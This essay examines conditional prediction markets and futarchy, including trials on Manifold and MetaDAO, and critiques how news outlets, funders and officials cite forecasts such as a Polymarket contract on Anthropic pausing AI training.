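In *Mantic Monday*, Scott Alexander proposed a remedy that doesn't require randomizing the decision. It adds a second pair of markets, in which traders predict what the conditional prices will be just before the decision. These markets pay out whichever way the decision goes.

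His example is an election in which Democratic policies would raise economic growth by three percentage points more than Republican ones. There is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil before the vote, which would help both the economy and the Republicans' chances of winning. Ordinary conditional markets would show a Democratic advantage of only 1.4 points, because Republican victories would tend to coincide with oil. By the eve of the election everyone knows whether oil has been found, and the conditional prices differ by three points either way. Traders who predict those prices in advance should therefore expect a three-point gap too.

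The AI law works the same way. If everyone will know by the eve of the vote whether the year is dangerous, the price with the law will be 20% in 30% of cases and 5% in the rest, for an average of 9.5%, compared with 19% without the law.

As Alexander acknowledges, the method fails if something that affects both the decision and the outcome is still hidden the day before. In the classified briefing example, the second pair of markets would predict 14.5% and 12.9%. The proposal also doubles the number of markets, and thinly traded ones could be manipulated on the final day.

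Dynomight and Hanson disagree less than their titles suggest. Dynomight wants more conditional markets, provided that people treat them like observational studies, as one piece of evidence among several. Hanson agrees that a badly timed market misleads. They disagree about how often a real decision-maker can avoid this problem. A board that dismisses a chief executive at a scheduled meeting probably can, but a legislature that amends an AI bill for months while companies brief its members in private will find it much harder.

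### What happened when people tried it

Metaculus has offered pairs of conditional questions, in which forecasters estimate the chance of an outcome if a policy is adopted and if it isn't. Schwarz wrote in Asterisk that the people who might have used the answers did not use them, and that technical obstacles discouraged forecasters.

Some of the reluctance may be financial, since traders lock up money in a bet that may end in a refund. Manifold's newsletter gives the example of a contract priced at 50% that a trader thinks should be at 80%. The contract has an even chance of being cancelled and takes several years to resolve. According to the newsletter, the trade isn't worth making when a savings account pays 4%. This is slightly too pessimistic, because over five years the trade would turn 50 cents into 65 on average, compared with 61 in the bank. But someone who thought the right price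 was 70% would do better with the savings account, so pricing errors of up to about 20 points could persist.

A few small trials did lead to action. In *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy*, a blogger set up Manifold markets on the results of possible randomised self-experiments, ran two of the experiments and scored the markets. The blogger assigned treatments at random, which avoided the confounding problem. The 0.836 bits in the title equal odds of about 1.8 to 1 in favour of futarchy, and the blogger called the calculation "very bad statistical practice".

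Manifold users also played rock-paper-scissors by futarchy against a user called Tumbles. In each round, traders bet on whether Manifold would win the match if it played rock, paper or scissors, and the option with the highest price became its move. Tumbles had to commit to a move before betting started but could trade until 12 hours before the round ended, which gave him a chance to mislead the other traders. Manifold won 4–3. The match showed that a group can make binding decisions this way, but it is little evidence that those decisions are good, because someone choosing moves at random would win half of such matches.

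The conditional markets with the highest stakes so far are in cryptocurrency, where some blockchain organisations, such as MetaDAO, use them to make binding decisions. For each proposal, the organisation runs two markets in its own token. Trades in the first market count only if the proposal passes, and trades in the second count only if it fails. The proposal passes if the token's price is higher in the first market.

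That gives people a strong reason to manipulate it. Suppose a proposal would pay its author $100,000 from the organisation's treasury. The author profits if pushing up the "pass" price costs less than that. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes several ways a proposer could raise the "pass" price without creating matching value for token holders. It concludes that such a system still needs human reviewers to screen proposals. Hanson and Oprea argue that manipulators subsidise better-informed traders, but this is less reassuring here because a manipulator who wins the vote can recover the loss.

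## How journalists, funders and officials cite the forecasts

Many people who have never visited a prediction market now see market prices in the news. In August, Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* that CNN had named Kalshi its official prediction-markets partner and that Dow Jones was planning to add Polymarket data to *The Wall Street Journal*, *Barron's* and MarketWatch.

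In July, ChatGPT began showing Kalshi's odds on World Cup matches. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* that users could not bet through the feature, and that the odds were labeled "Source: Kalshi" but had no link, so users couldn't click through to a contract's rules or volume. Extending the feature to AI contracts would create a conflict of interest, because OpenAI's own announcements settle some of those contracts.

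Commentators also use prices to judge how much a news event matters. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a contract tracking the company's expected value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two. *Mantic Monday* concluded that the designation had "No effect!", although Polymarket's odds of a valuation above $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76% and recovered only to 83%. Comparing prices before and after an event is still sensible, since any constant bias in the contract largely cancels out.

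Market prices are weaker evidence when they reflect what reporters already know. In August, Polymarket and Kalshi gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, and she narrowly lost. Kalshi's founders correctly replied that a 95% favourite should lose one time in 20. But polls had also pointed to an easy win, so a reporter who cited both polls and markets was probably counting much of the same evidence twice. Polymarket then deleted a post on X that had put Hong's chances at 96%, so anyone who judges the exchange by its old posts may undercount its misses.

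### A 40% chance of a pause

On 10 October 2026, Polymarket posted on X that there was a 40% chance of Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of the month. The investment news site 24/7 Wall St. used that post as the only source for its article *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026).

Traders had some reason to expect a pause. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development and warned that rogue AI agents might overrun the internet within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*.

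24/7 Wall St. told investors that 40% was too high to ignore because traders had real money at risk, but it gave neither the contract's rules nor its trading volume. It also called the pause a "tail risk", although that term means something very unlikely. It predicted that a pause of any length would hit suppliers of chips and power first, but that depends on which work stops. A company that postpones one training run can use the same chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments.

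On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company had planned to start in November, and smaller research projects would continue, according to an automated news summary, AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026).

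The delay came too late for the October contract, which presumably resolved No unless its rules counted something milder. If it did resolve No, the 40% forecast has a squared error of 0.16. Someone who remembered only the headline might think that traders had predicted the delay, and perhaps they had. If they thought a pause had the same chance of starting each day, a 40% chance over three weeks implies a 71% chance by 30 November.

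It's also unclear whether Anthropic's delay would count as a pause in AI training, even without the deadline. The first wording below is hypothetical. The second comes from a Metaculus question copied in Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, and the third from Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*.

| What the company has to do | Would a delay like Anthropic's count? |
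|---|---|
| Stop all AI training | No, if its smaller projects involve any training |
| Announce a pause in all training runs above a certain size, for safety reasons and for any length of time | Probably, if no other large run continues |
| Announce a pause or "meaningful limitation" on AI development, mainly for safety reasons | Yes, if the company is large enough |

Polymarket's post is compatible with all three.

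Forty minutes after that post, Polymarket gave a 6% chance that "the AI bubble bursts" by the end of the year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) presented this as a 94% chance that the AI trade would hold, but did not say what would count as the bubble bursting. AI shares could fall a long way without meeting the contract's definition.

EconoTimes' *Kalshi Puts Anthropic IPO Announcement Odds Near Zero Before Nov. 1* (2026) is more careful. It gives the deadlines of two contracts on Anthropic's stock-market plans, dates the later contract's 75% price to 19 October, and explains that prices reflect traders' expectations, not a statement from Anthropic. However, that price was about a week old when the article came out.

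### Missing volumes and definitions

A price can look like a forecast even when almost nobody is trading. In June 2026, Orrery's *Will Anthropic IPO by October 31, 2026?* listed a Polymarket price of 43 cents. The market had $298 in liquidity, no trades in the past 24 hours and a 73-cent gap between the highest price a buyer was offering and the lowest price a seller would accept. If 43 cents was the midpoint, those prices were 6.5 and 79.5 cents. Reporting that traders saw a 43% chance would have been misleading.

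Reporters who cite trading volume can still pick the wrong figure. In early November, Polymarket showed a total volume of $319,365 for its market on Anthropic's valuation. Only $67,976 of that, about a fifth, was traded on the range priced at 65.5%.

News reports can also mislead readers when they cite forecast dates. In 2023, The Decoder ran the headline "Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026". That date was the median forecast for "weakly general" AI, which only has to pass four specific tests. The median for the more demanding general AI question was October 2031. The headline also left out the range, so readers couldn't tell that forecasters gave an even chance of a later date.

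### Funders and advisers

Open Philanthropy paid for AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019, and the questions it commissioned also ran on Hypermind. It has also funded the development of Metaculus' platform. Its 2023 review scored the forecasts' accuracy but gave no example of a grant that depended on them, so the commission does not show that Open Philanthropy acted on the forecasts.

The review also gives funders some reason to consider a selected panel instead of an open crowd. In a separate tournament around the start of 2020, Metaculus put AI questions to a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. The panel's average log score (higher is better) on numeric questions was 1.77, compared with 0.70 on the questions Open Philanthropy had commissioned. But only 11 of the panel's numeric questions had resolved, and they may have been easier.

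80,000 Hours, which advises people on their careers, uses the Metaculus forecast for general AI as one of five sources on when AGI will arrive. It says the question is both too strict, because it requires robotics, and too lenient, because a system could pass without being able to do most remote jobs. It also warns that Metaculus forecasters seem unusually interested in AI.

80,000 Hours lists Metaculus under "expert forecasters", though anyone can join and the median gives no extra weight to people with good records. It has also updated the text of its article but not the summary table. The text gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2029, as of February 2026, while the table gives a 25% chance by 2027, as of January 2025. Both figures have dates, but someone who copies the table today will quote a forecast that is nearly two years old.

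The article concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility but that many experts expect it to take much longer. The Metaculus figure probably made little difference to this conclusion, because without it the dates for a 25% chance of AGI would still range from 2026 (leaders of AI companies) to 2047 (a 2022 panel of superforecasters).

### Officials

Clear cases of officials relying on a platform's AI forecast are hard to find. US and British intelligence agencies have tried internal prediction markets, but Dan Schwarz writes in Asterisk that the trials were all small. He also doubts how useful AI markets are, including to policymakers choosing a regulation.

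Public forecasts appear in writing on foreign policy. Schwarz describes an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, about the days before the American strikes on Iran in June 2025. Many Middle East experts had dismissed the possibility of an attack, while prediction markets gave a 58% chance of strikes that week. The article cited the forecast to make a point after the event rather than to make a decision. Writers are also more likely to remember a forecast that came true.

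When an official cites an AGI date in a speech or hearing, the forecast merely illustrates their argument if they would have proposed the same policy with a date ten years later.

### Whether published odds change anything

Nechepurenko argues that published odds can affect the events they forecast. Donors, journalists and party officials all see the same number, know that others see it too, and may act on it. A candidate given an 80% chance of winning might then attract more money and become more likely to win. High odds of an AI accident might instead lead companies to take precautions that prevent it.

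Nechepurenko expects a price change to have more influence if it lasts. In 2024, Donald Trump's price on Polymarket jumped about 11 points around the June debate but four hours later was only 2 points above where it started. It jumped by a similar amount after the assassination attempt in July and stayed there. Nechepurenko's index of a signal's credibility multiplies three factors: how well price moves persist, how one-sided the trading is, and how widely positions are spread among traders. But one person buying through several accounts, as a French trader did that autumn, could look like broad agreement.

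The index uses trading data to predict influence and does not measure what donors or voters did. Polymarket's odds that Joe Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% before the debate to roughly 50% the next day, but donors and party officials had watched the debate too. Nechepurenko does not claim that the market caused their panic, and cites research that found the effects of public forecasts were mixed and often overstated.

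Schwarz sees the opposite problem, that institutions hardly use the forecasts. He writes that Metaculus has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with "minimal institutional impact". Kalshi's weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations averaged only $8,000 in volume, and no hospital system or public health agency seems to have adopted them. Schwarz has a commercial interest in this argument because he now runs a company that provides AI forecasters, but he is also criticising the record of a platform where he was an executive.

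These views are compatible because a price can affect what people discuss or believe without changing what institutions do. Schwarz himself cancelled a trip in February 2020 after learning about COVID-19 from Metaculus. The random bets that Rasooly and Rozzi placed on Manifold still affected prices two months later, perhaps partly because traders treated the altered prices as information.

There is little direct evidence on how AI forecasts affect beliefs or decisions. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon could attract investment that speeds up AI, or persuade governments to slow it down. The pause contract probably did not cause Anthropic's delay, because the company had its own safety reasons and Polymarket's post had no replies, reposts or likes when 24/7 Wall St. copied it. A chatbot company could test whether odds change beliefs by showing them to a random half of the users who ask about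 an event, then asking both halves what they expect.

### Six facts to include

A careful citation gives six facts. The table compares the pause headline with what a reporter could have written about Metaculus' general AI question in the same month.

| Fact | Pause headline | General AI question |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Anthropic "pauses AI training", undefined | One system passes four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and assembling a model car |
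| Date of the forecast | 10 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
| Value and range | 40%, with no bid or offer | Median November 2030; middle half March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Forecasters or volume | Missing | About 1,900 forecasters |
| Resolution rule | Missing | Metaculus administrators apply the published criteria, which also allow a credible statement from developers or a panel vote |
| Record on similar questions | Missing | Better than an uninformed forecast on 88 numeric and date questions about AI by 2023, but little evidence on distant dates |
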